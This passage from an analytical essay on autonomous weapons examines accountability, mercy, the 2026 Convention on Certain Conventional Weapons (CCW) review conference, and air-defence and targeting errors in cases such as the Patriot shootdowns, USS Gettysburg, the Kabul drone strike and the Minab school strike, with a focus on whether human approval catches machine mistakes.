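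One remedy would be to hold commanders responsible for a robot's crimes, as they are for crimes committed by their units. Horowitz observes that this would encourage commanders to use robots only where they were confident of the results. It would also be unfair to a commander whose robot malfunctioned through no fault of their own.

The accountability argument counts against mines at least as strongly as against armed robots, because whoever laid a mine did not choose its victim and may have left years before. It mostly does not apply to artillery and cruise missiles, since somebody usually chose the place and time of the attack. Barrage fire is a more borderline case, but the troops at least know where they are shooting.

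A hurried approval would link a person to each attack without necessarily making anyone guilty. Under the law as Heller describes it, an operator who approves a strike after one second because he honestly believes the machine is right would not be guilty of a war crime, however careless he was. His superiors might still blame him for an error he had no realistic chance of catching, which would protect the designers more than the victims.

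### Mercy

At Anzio in Italy during the Second World War, British soldiers spotted a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was in their line of fire. The law allowed them to kill him. They talked it over and decided to scare him away instead. An autonomous weapon would have fired if he matched its target profile.

The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues that soldiers must keep the freedom not to pull the trigger, because an enemy is still "a fellow human being with one life to live". Human Rights Watch similarly describes compassion as an important safeguard against killing civilians.

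Heller, who takes the Anzio story from the philosopher Michael Walzer, rejects both arguments. He points out that most civilian deaths in combat are accidents or mistakes. Mistaken identity caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq by one estimate, and 50% of those in Afghanistan by another. Compassion cannot save people if a soldier sincerely believes they are enemies.

He also thinks that soldiers asked to murder civilians are far more likely to obey than to refuse. A monitoring project lists 20 conflicts in which armed groups or governments deliberately kill more than 1,000 civilians a year. A program like Arkin's ethical governor might block attacks on anyone it identified as a civilian, and engineers could require two people to approve any change to that rule.

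That safeguard works only if the weapon's owners want it. A government planning a massacre could leave the rule out, whereas it would have to persuade or frighten human soldiers into taking part. The figures on massacres don't show how often soldiers refuse, because massacres that never happened aren't counted.

Sparing a lawful target is a different matter. The British soldiers' sergeant said they should have killed the German, because he would now tell his friends where their trenches were. Heller adds that a spared soldier may kill others later, and that an army that showed too much mercy would lose, which would be bad if it was defending its country. He also thinks such mercy is rare, since about 90% of American soldiers in Vietnam fired at the enemy in combat.

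These objections are in tension, because if soldiers seldom spare an enemy, the practice is unlikely to lose them a war. Leveringhaus wants to keep open the choice to show mercy, which is a modest benefit but matters a great deal to anyone who is spared. He doesn't want soldiers to show mercy every time, and accepts that it might be wrong to spare members of a militia who are about to commit a massacre.

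Mercy depends on seeing the target, so the argument counts against mines, most artillery and cruise missiles as much as against autonomous weapons. Heller doubts that the argument helps much even with drones, because their operators may see people as little more than smudges on a screen. Operators with a clearer picture could more easily feel pity.

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can show mercy only if they have some time and can see more than a label. The soldiers at Anzio had time to argue about what to do, but an operator hurried into approving a strike doesn't.

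### If war becomes less costly

Heller finds none of these as persuasive as the worry that governments would be more willing to fight if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk. If autonomous weapons also killed fewer civilians, that would remove another restraint. In experiments with the public in two Western countries, the political scientists Robert Johns and Graeme Davies found that support for military action fell as the number of foreign civilian deaths rose. The effect was much the same even when the civilians belonged to a different religion.

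But he thinks this objection applies to too many other weapons. Bombers, drones and long-range missiles also protect the soldiers who use them, and a ban intended to make war harder to wage would endanger troops defending their own country as well as those invading another. The objection also gives little reason to prefer semi-autonomous weapons, which can protect a distant operator just as well.

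### What campaigners want to ban

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, and restrict the rest, A News reported. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any that people cannot meaningfully control. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition jointly asked governments to spend one year negotiating a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

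The bans correspond roughly to the three moral arguments. Banning machines from targeting people would protect dignity and leave room for mercy, and banning unpredictable weapons would make it easier to hold commanders responsible. The UN human rights office adds that, without a ban on weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals might get hold of them.

These proposals are narrower than the dignity argument. A weapon that hunts tanks is aimed at an object, but it also kills the crew, and nobody has considered those particular people. The ICRC would restrict such a weapon but not necessarily ban it. Sparrow's proposed ban covers anti-tank robots, although his definition leaves out automatic ship guns such as the Phalanx.

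Predictable weapons can still do terrible harm. Horowitz notes that the Harpy will destroy a radar whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school. Its behaviour is simple enough to predict, so a ban on unpredictable weapons would not cover it. Protecting the school would require limits on where and when a commander could launch the Harpy.

Heller prefers what the engineer M.L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before a mission, people would check that the intended targets are lawful and that the weapon can attack them at least as well as soldiers could. They would do this away from the fighting, with time to think. This proposal is close to the view that commanders can exercise judgment before launch, and it would not satisfy anyone who thinks a person must make each decision to kill.

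### The Review Conference of November 2026

On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision the majority supports.

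Its members met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. They had several proposals for what the group of government experts should do next.

| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the members' meeting in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
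| Another proposal in the conference documents | A new protocol | Draft for the members' meeting in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal status is still open | Report to the members' meeting in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that governments could apply a non-binding text immediately and revise it as technology changed. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if militaries used them properly. The seven states replied in effect that the experts had talked long enough, and that governments should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating.

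Members agreed that the experts would draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". The Swiss broadcaster RTS reported that the United States and Russia had opposed binding rules, but the conference's final document does not identify which states objected.

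This goes further than the experts' 2023 mandate, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument. The conference formally endorsed the elements the experts had agreed in September, including limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation, and a way to deactivate it where feasible. These elements also rule out transferring responsibility to machines. But the ICRC complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law. They had not agreed to ban weapons that target people, and a ban on unpredictable weapons was dropped from the final text despite wide support.

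Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said that more than 95 countries had supported a treaty during the conference, as A News reported. The campaign has suggested that negotiations could also begin in the General Assembly, where a majority is enough.

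A treaty made there would bind only the countries that joined it, so it could leave out those most likely to build these weapons. The convention's protocols also bind only the countries that join them. The protocol banning blinding laser weapons, which governments adopted in 1995 before anyone had used such weapons in war, had 111 parties in May 2026, out of the convention's 128 members. The experts are due to start work on the new instrument on 1 March 2027, and they too must agree on their report by consensus.

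## Whether operators catch or contain the machine's mistakes

When a weapon picks the wrong target, an operator who notices the mistake can prevent the harm by refusing the attack. An operator who approves the attack can still contain the harm by learning what it hit and refusing the next one. Scharre relies mainly on containment, but the people under the first attack are protected only if the operator can see that the machine is wrong.

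The best evidence on whether operators catch or contain the machine's mistakes comes from air defence, where militaries have used highly automated systems for decades. Investigators have reconstructed several cases in which these systems shot down the wrong aircraft.

### The Patriot's two modes

The Patriot is an American system of radars, computers and missiles that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has studied the Patriot since the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

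Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the radar picture is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage every step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accidents.

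The Army came home proud of the Patriot, then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the risks of automated air defence, but it had no effect. An officer who had helped investigate the 2003 accidents later told him that the paper had predicted everything.

### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

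1. The Tornado carried an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) device, which answers a coded radio challenge to show that an aircraft is friendly. Ground crew checked it before the flight and it worked. It then failed, probably through a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit.
2. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
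3. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.
4. A symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an encrypted challenge and got no answer. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded that code into the battery's equipment.
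5. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The inquiry thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. FlightGlobal also reports less than a minute, and says the crew were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at under ten seconds, which may refer only to the last stage of the decision.

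The two governments also stressed different causes. The American military traced the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty IFF, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a working IFF would have prevented the accident, but it also listed the Patriot's criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as contributing factors.

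According to the British account, the crew made the decision and launched, so this looks like a case of people approving a machine's mistake. Their one independent check, the IFF challenge, failed at the same moment the computer's classification did.

### The American F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby, so a Patriot in automatic mode could not fire until somebody brought a launcher to "ready". Hawley believes commanders wanted a second check before any shot. In April, however, the new step caused an accident.

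1. Electromagnetic interference between radars made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director meant to prepare for a shot, not to order one.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or forgot. The first launcher to become ready fired.
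4. The missile was a new type that uses its own seeker to find the target at the end of its flight. It found no ballistic missile. It found a US Navy F/A-18, and killed the pilot.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official finding slightly differently, with operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistaking the jet for an Iraqi missile. In both accounts, people in three places accepted the same false information. Scharre hopes that different operators will make different mistakes, but these operators all relied on Patriot equipment for their information.

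An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

The F/A-18 shootdown is weaker evidence against human approval than the Tornado shootdown, because nobody knew they were approving a shot. It still shows that requiring a human action gives little protection if the person taking it does not understand what the machine will do next.

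### How the shooting stopped

People did in a sense contain the fault, since the Patriots shot down no more aircraft in that campaign, but it took two accidents and an order from outside the batteries. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the particular shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the war. Hawley considers it lucky that there were no more missiles to shoot at.

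The loss of two aircraft was still small compared with what might have happened. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, reported that the coalition had about 60 Patriot units in the field and that the encrypted IFF system had "performed very poorly". If nobody could have switched the units off, the same weaknesses would have kept endangering every flight.

However, this did not require a person to approve every shot. The Air Force could have withdrawn authority from a Patriot in automatic mode just as easily, provided it could reach the crew. The episode therefore supports keeping a way to stop a weapon, which a supervised weapon also has, and counts against a weapon that nobody can contact after launch.

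### Why the crews' trust seemed reasonable

American Patriots fired at 11 targets in the campaign: nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, the Tornado and the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. Patriots shot down two of these aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. A crew could watch friendly aircraft come and go for weeks without seeing the system make a serious mistake. Yet two of the 11 shots, or 18%, were wrong. There were over 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, so even rare errors made up a large share of the alarms.

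Operators need to know how often an alarm is false, and they do not learn this from long experience watching a quiet screen. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." What he saw as the operators' "absolute trust in automation" also worried him.

Gaps in the crews' training made this worse. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports an Army briefing that said Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". According to Hawley, earlier tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training did not cover this.

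### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the Patriot, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to the encrypted IFF system and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army changed the chain of command for firing decisions to add oversight, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and taught operators to question the computer's classifications.

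These changes did not quickly solve the problem. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software together with a coordination centre, similar to an Aegis warship's control room, that would take firing decisions away from "two people inside a van". Simulated shoot-downs of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test, which Hawley's team helped evaluate.

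This evidence is unusually relevant because the test used soldiers operating the real system after the Army had set out to fix it. But Hawley doesn't count the errors, and he says the crews arrived badly trained, so the test can't show how operators with good training would have done. Ten years later he wrote that the Army had still not lengthened training substantially, and that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising such a machine. He considered an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew to be fully automated.

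### Two Aegis cruisers

In the Patriot cases the machine gave operators wrong information, but operators can also misread correct information, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did on 3 July 1988. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off and flew towards it. The ship's Aegis air defence system correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, and the airliner was transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported a fighter descending towards the ship. The captain fired, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

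Arkin cites the Vincennes in his case for autonomous weapons, but the incident is weaker evidence against an operator who can only refuse what a machine proposes, because the Vincennes crew identified the target and chose to attack it themselves. An Aegis system in automatic mode might also have attacked the airliner. The outcome would have depended on the settings the captain had chosen, and an unidentified aircraft heading for a ship during a battle might have matched them.

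The USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, fired on two American jets over the Red Sea in December 2024. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe the Navy's investigation.

1. The cruiser was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which had launched strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen that evening. The Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected.
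2. Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks, but the people on watch did not know that it was not working.
3. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. A radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble of its own.
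4. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Two F/A-18s returning to the carrier appeared as "unknown", and the crew took the first for a Houthi cruise missile.
5. The ship fired a missile at each jet within about a minute. The two people in the first jet ejected just before the missile reached it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

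The investigators blamed the captain as well as the equipment. They concluded that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and Task & Purpose quotes them as calling it "neither reasonable nor prudent". U.S. Fleet Forces Command also criticised a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that others on board did not do enough to challenge the mistake. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025.

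The Gettysburg case fits poorly with Scharre's argument, because the ship made a second wrongful attack even though people made the decisions to fire. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes, and the crew ignored or did not hear other calls to stop. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

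Approving each attack separately contains a fault only if the operator learns of the first mistaken attack before approving the next one. If a ship fired once a minute and its crew took five minutes to learn of an error, it could attack five friendly aircraft even with a person approving every shot. The operator of a radar-hunting drone would usually have more time between targets, so separate approval should work better there.

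The four cases look like this side by side.

| Case | Was the machine's information right? | What people did | Friendly or civilian aircraft attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Yes | Misread it and fired | One |
| Tornado, 2003 | No | Believed it and fired | One |
| F/A-18, 2003 | No | Readied the launchers without realising that one would fire | One |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Partly; the jets were real but the identification systems had failed | Took the jets for threats and fired | Two |

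Nobody in any of these cases caught a machine's mistake in time. But these cases are a biased sample, because investigators study the aircraft that crews shot down, not the occasions when a crew rightly held fire. Estimating how often operators prevent wrongful attacks would require a record of the shots they refused and how many of those refusals were correct.

After the Gettysburg accident, the Navy found that the fault in how Aegis worked with IFF extended beyond one cruiser, and it spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. This supports Scharre's warning that identical systems share their faults. People did contain this fault, but over months rather than minutes.

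### Why people approve bad advice

Automation bias is one reason the Patriot crews believed their screens. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how this bias develops. It is a position paper with no new experiments, and it is about people who supervise AI agents, such as programs that write software. But several of the problems it describes would also affect someone who approves targets.

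People who see a machine's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. Those who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Over time, they also lose the skill they need to spot errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for its failure. The Patriot officers' atrophied skills fit her description closely.

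Expertise does not fully protect against this. Mitchell and her colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed automatic tests. An operator might likewise assume a target is genuine because it has passed the weapon's checks, as the Tornado had.

A broader 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues examined how well people and AI work together. According to the summary in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), people and AI together did significantly worse on average, across more than 100 studies, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Performance also fell when the AI alone was better than the person, and rose when it was not.

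Approving a target is a decision, so the result is evidence against the idea that a person and a machine will naturally correct each other. It suggests that a very accurate weapon could become less accurate when an operator is added. But the analysis compares the team with whichever member performs better alone, so a team can do worse by that measure and still do better than the person would without the machine.

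An operator can make a weapon safer while lowering its overall accuracy. In an invented example, a weapon proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 50 are wrongful. The operator refuses 20 of those but also refuses 60 of the 950 legitimate ones. Total errors rise from 50 to 90, so accuracy drops from 95% to 91%, but wrongful attacks fall from 50 to 30. In a study that scored all errors alike, this operator would seem to have made matters worse.

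### How good an operator has to be

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what a mistaken refusal costs. Let w be the share of proposed attacks that are wrongful. Let c be the chance that the operator refuses a wrongful attack, and f the chance that the operator refuses a legitimate one. Let H be the harm from a wrongful attack and L the loss from refusing a legitimate one. Leaving aside delay and repeated faults, approval reduces the total harm if

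w × c × H > (1 − w) × f × L.

Rearranged, this gives the least that an operator must achieve:

c / f > ((1 − w) / w) × (L / H).

The left side is a ratio that measures how well the operator tells bad proposals from good ones. It equals 1 for an operator who refuses at random.

| Share of proposals that are wrongful | Ratio needed if both mistakes are equally bad | Ratio needed if a wrongful attack is 100 times worse |
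|---|---|---|
| 18% (the Patriot's record in 2003) | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 9.99 |

For a Patriot crew, failing to shoot down a real missile could be at least as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, particularly when commanders feared chemical warheads. For its refusals to do more good than harm, the crew would have had to be at least four or five times as likely to refuse a bad shot as a good one. That would have been difficult with a minute to decide and no working identification friend or foe (IFF) signal.

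The value of operator approval depends as much on the mission as on the operator. When a drone hunts radars, missing a target matters less, because a radar that escapes today may still be there tomorrow. If a wrongful attack is 100 times worse than a missed target, almost any operator who can distinguish valid targets from wrong ones at all is worth having until the machine's error rate falls below 1%.

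As machines improve, operators have to perform better to be useful. An operator who was useful when one proposal in 20 was wrongful may do more harm than good when it is one in 1,000, even if they are no worse at the job. This is consistent with the performance loss that Vaccaro and her colleagues found when the AI was better than the human. But this argument applies only to preventing mistakes. There would still be reason to keep someone who could stop the weapon if a rare fault made it attack the wrong target repeatedly.

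### Twenty seconds for each target

The air defence crews rushed because they thought a missile was coming at them, but operators have reportedly also rushed when they faced no such threat. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used software called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza as possible targets for bombing. Unnamed intelligence officers told the outlets that they often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man.

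The army denied that it used an AI system to identify terrorists. It described the software as a database that helps analysts combine information from different sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The account of the 20 seconds comes from anonymous officers, and outsiders cannot check how typical it was.

If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because a person approved each target and other people carried out the attack. But this approval could have prevented few errors. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour. Checking that a target was a man would reveal that the software had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked a male civilian.

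Containment would probably have failed too. When a weapon hits friendly forces, survivors call on the radio or an aircraft fails to return, and commanders have strong reasons to find out why. When it kills a civilian whom the software has labelled a militant, the attack report may record a militant's death. The operator then gets no warning and approves the next target with the same confidence. An operator may therefore be much better at containing friendly fire than harm to civilians, unless someone investigates the strikes afterwards and tells the operator what they find.

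### When approval is a real check

Operators need enough time to do something useful. In the Tornado's case, a short delay might have been enough for the computer to correct itself. But looking at the same wrong symbol for a few more seconds achieves little, and when a real missile is coming, the delay may get people killed. A commander who has a choice can give operators more time by limiting how many targets each one has to approve. The officers in the Lavender reports could have taken longer if their superiors had wanted fewer targets.

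The operator also needs information that does not depend on the part of the weapon that has failed. The F-15E crew over Serbia had such information when their camera showed a church where headquarters had told them to expect a radar. The Patriot crew might have got it from the unencrypted IFF code or a better link to headquarters, and the British inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado.

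A second source of information can mislead if nobody knows that it is broken. A friendly aircraft with a failed IFF device sends no reply, and neither does an enemy missile. A ship whose own IFF equipment has failed also receives no reply from friendly aircraft. After the Tornado accident, the commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off. He also wanted a cockpit warning for every way in which the device could fail. Measures like these may improve the operator's judgment more than advice to be vigilant.

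Training has to include cases in which the machine is wrong. The Army's investigators criticised Patriot training for "rote drills", and the Defense Science Board wanted exercises that would confuse and surprise crews. Such exercises would also let commanders measure how often a crew refuses bad shots and how often it refuses good ones, which they cannot learn from real accidents. Mitchell and her colleagues suggest rotating operators before their attention fades and building in pauses that make them think. Where there is time, an operator could also record a judgment before seeing the machine's.

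Even a well-informed operator can stop a machine's mistake only if they feel free to refuse to fire. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, and they might have been killed by a missile if they had wrongly held fire. The Army's culture had also taught them to trust the system without question. Operators in that position will tend to fire when in doubt, even if they have the formal authority to refuse.

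## Whether machines identify targets better than people do

A person who approves attacks can correct the machine only if they recognise some targets it gets wrong. Arkin hopes that robots will one day identify targets better than soldiers do. People could certainly do better. By the two estimates Heller cites, mistaken identity caused 50% to 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Those figures are shares of deaths, so they do not measure how often people misidentify a target. If 20 of every 1,000 strikes killed civilians, and half of those 20 involved mistaken identity, the attackers would have been wrong about the target in only 1% of all strikes. To do better, a machine would have to misidentify the target in fewer than 1% of strikes.

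### The different ways civilians die

CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, analysed more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm from 20 years of operations. Its *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* reports that every incident involved at least one of 12 "pathways to harm". CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021) sorts the harm into two types of misidentification, where attackers hit the person or object they aimed at but were wrong about who or what it was, and three types of collateral damage, where they also harmed people they were not aiming at.

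*Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal study, distinguishes five kinds of mistake in American counterterrorism strikes. Better recognition software could prevent some of them but would make little difference to others.

| Mistake | Could better recognition software prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The attackers misidentify the target | Yes, if the mistake is about what something looks like |
| They fail to notice civilians nearby | Yes, if the sensors can see the civilians |
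| A civilian enters the area after the weapon's release | Only if the weapon can still turn away |
| The strike sets off a second explosion | Rarely, because the explosives may be hidden |
| They misjudge in advance whether the civilian harm would be excessive | Only in part, by counting the people at risk |

If Heller's two estimates are right, a weapon that never misidentified anyone but was otherwise no better would still cause 30% to 50% of the deaths.

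### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. A strike cell in Qatar had the job of stopping attacks on the evacuation. It mistook an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, for a threat and followed his car around the city, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. The Intercept (2021) reports that the surveillance lasted eight hours. The dead were Ahmadi, three of his children, a cousin and five other children aged between two and seven, whom CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war, has named.

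The Pentagon defended the strike for weeks before calling it a "tragic mistake" (Michigan Public, 2021). Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then interviewed 29 people. He found no violation of law and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). His full report is classified.

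Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the strike cell missed evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch. Said told reporters that he had studied the data for weeks, whereas the cell had to decide within hours (Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*).

Confirmation bias is the habit of fitting new information to what one already believes. It can make long surveillance worse than useless, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a driver is carrying a bomb. The driver makes stops, meets people and loads his car. The analyst treats each of these acts as twice as likely if the driver is a bomber, so each one doubles the odds:

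odds after n acts = (1/1,000) × 2ⁿ.

After ten such acts the analyst puts the chance of a bomb at about 51%, and after 13 at about 89%. But if innocent drivers do these things just as often as bombers do, the acts are not evidence of a bomb, and the odds should still be 1 to 1,000.

A program that gave the same weight to the same acts would make the same mistake. Better image recognition would not have corrected it, because the strike cell could see that it was following a car but misjudged the purpose of the journey. However, software that searched the video for small figures might have spotted a child in the last two minutes and given the crew a reason to hold fire, while leaving the decision to people.

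Said advised against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this "very unique" one, which took place under high threat and in little time. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues instead that his own account raises serious questions about the methods behind the whole drone programme. Said's caution is reasonable when estimating an error rate, which a single strike cannot provide, but high threat and little time are common in war.

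### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials who put the death toll at 168 or more.

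The fullest published findings come from a UN fact-finding mission, which reported in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The school had been open since 2016 and had murals, signs and a playground. The mission said the US failure to update its targeting databases and confirm that the building was a military objective "went beyond mere negligence". The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than criminal conviction requires. The White House dismissed the UN body behind the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

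The US military has also investigated, but outsiders know about its inquiry only through unnamed officials. Two of them told The Intercept (2026) that investigators blamed a "targeting error" by the US military in their preliminary findings. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which other officials described the error. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site. Some analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database.

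Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform had displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). The Pentagon has not confirmed the allegation.

### What part AI played at Minab

In the war on Iran, American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. Senior officials said it helped them identify the most important targets and choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

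Accounts of AI's part in the mistake have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably a common human error rather than new technology. Bloomberg's later investigation drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, who said that some personnel had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

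These accounts are compatible. People may have entered the wrong classification years earlier, and later staff may have skipped a check because they assumed the software had done it. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that over-reliance on AI had "contributed" to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. The Pentagon said then that its investigation was continuing. As The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out, the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

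People approved a target list that included the school at Minab, and the missiles flew where people had sent them, so this was not a case of an autonomous weapon choosing the wrong target. The case does little to support human approval either, since the approval relied on the same outdated record as the software. NDTV reports that no specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the team of such specialists at Central Command, which ran the attack, from ten people to one. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping would have about 86 seconds for each, while ten people would have more than 14 minutes.

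More accurate guidance would not have saved the school. A missile that compared the building below it with a stored picture of its target might have found a perfect match. A program that compared old satellite images with new ones might have detected the playground. Palantir has reportedly changed its software since the strike to recheck targets for signs that they are invalid. Weapons that wait for human approval can use such a program too.

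### How software recognises a target

A recognition model is a program trained on labelled pictures to identify objects in new ones. The training pictures might be thousands of photographs in which people have marked the tanks.

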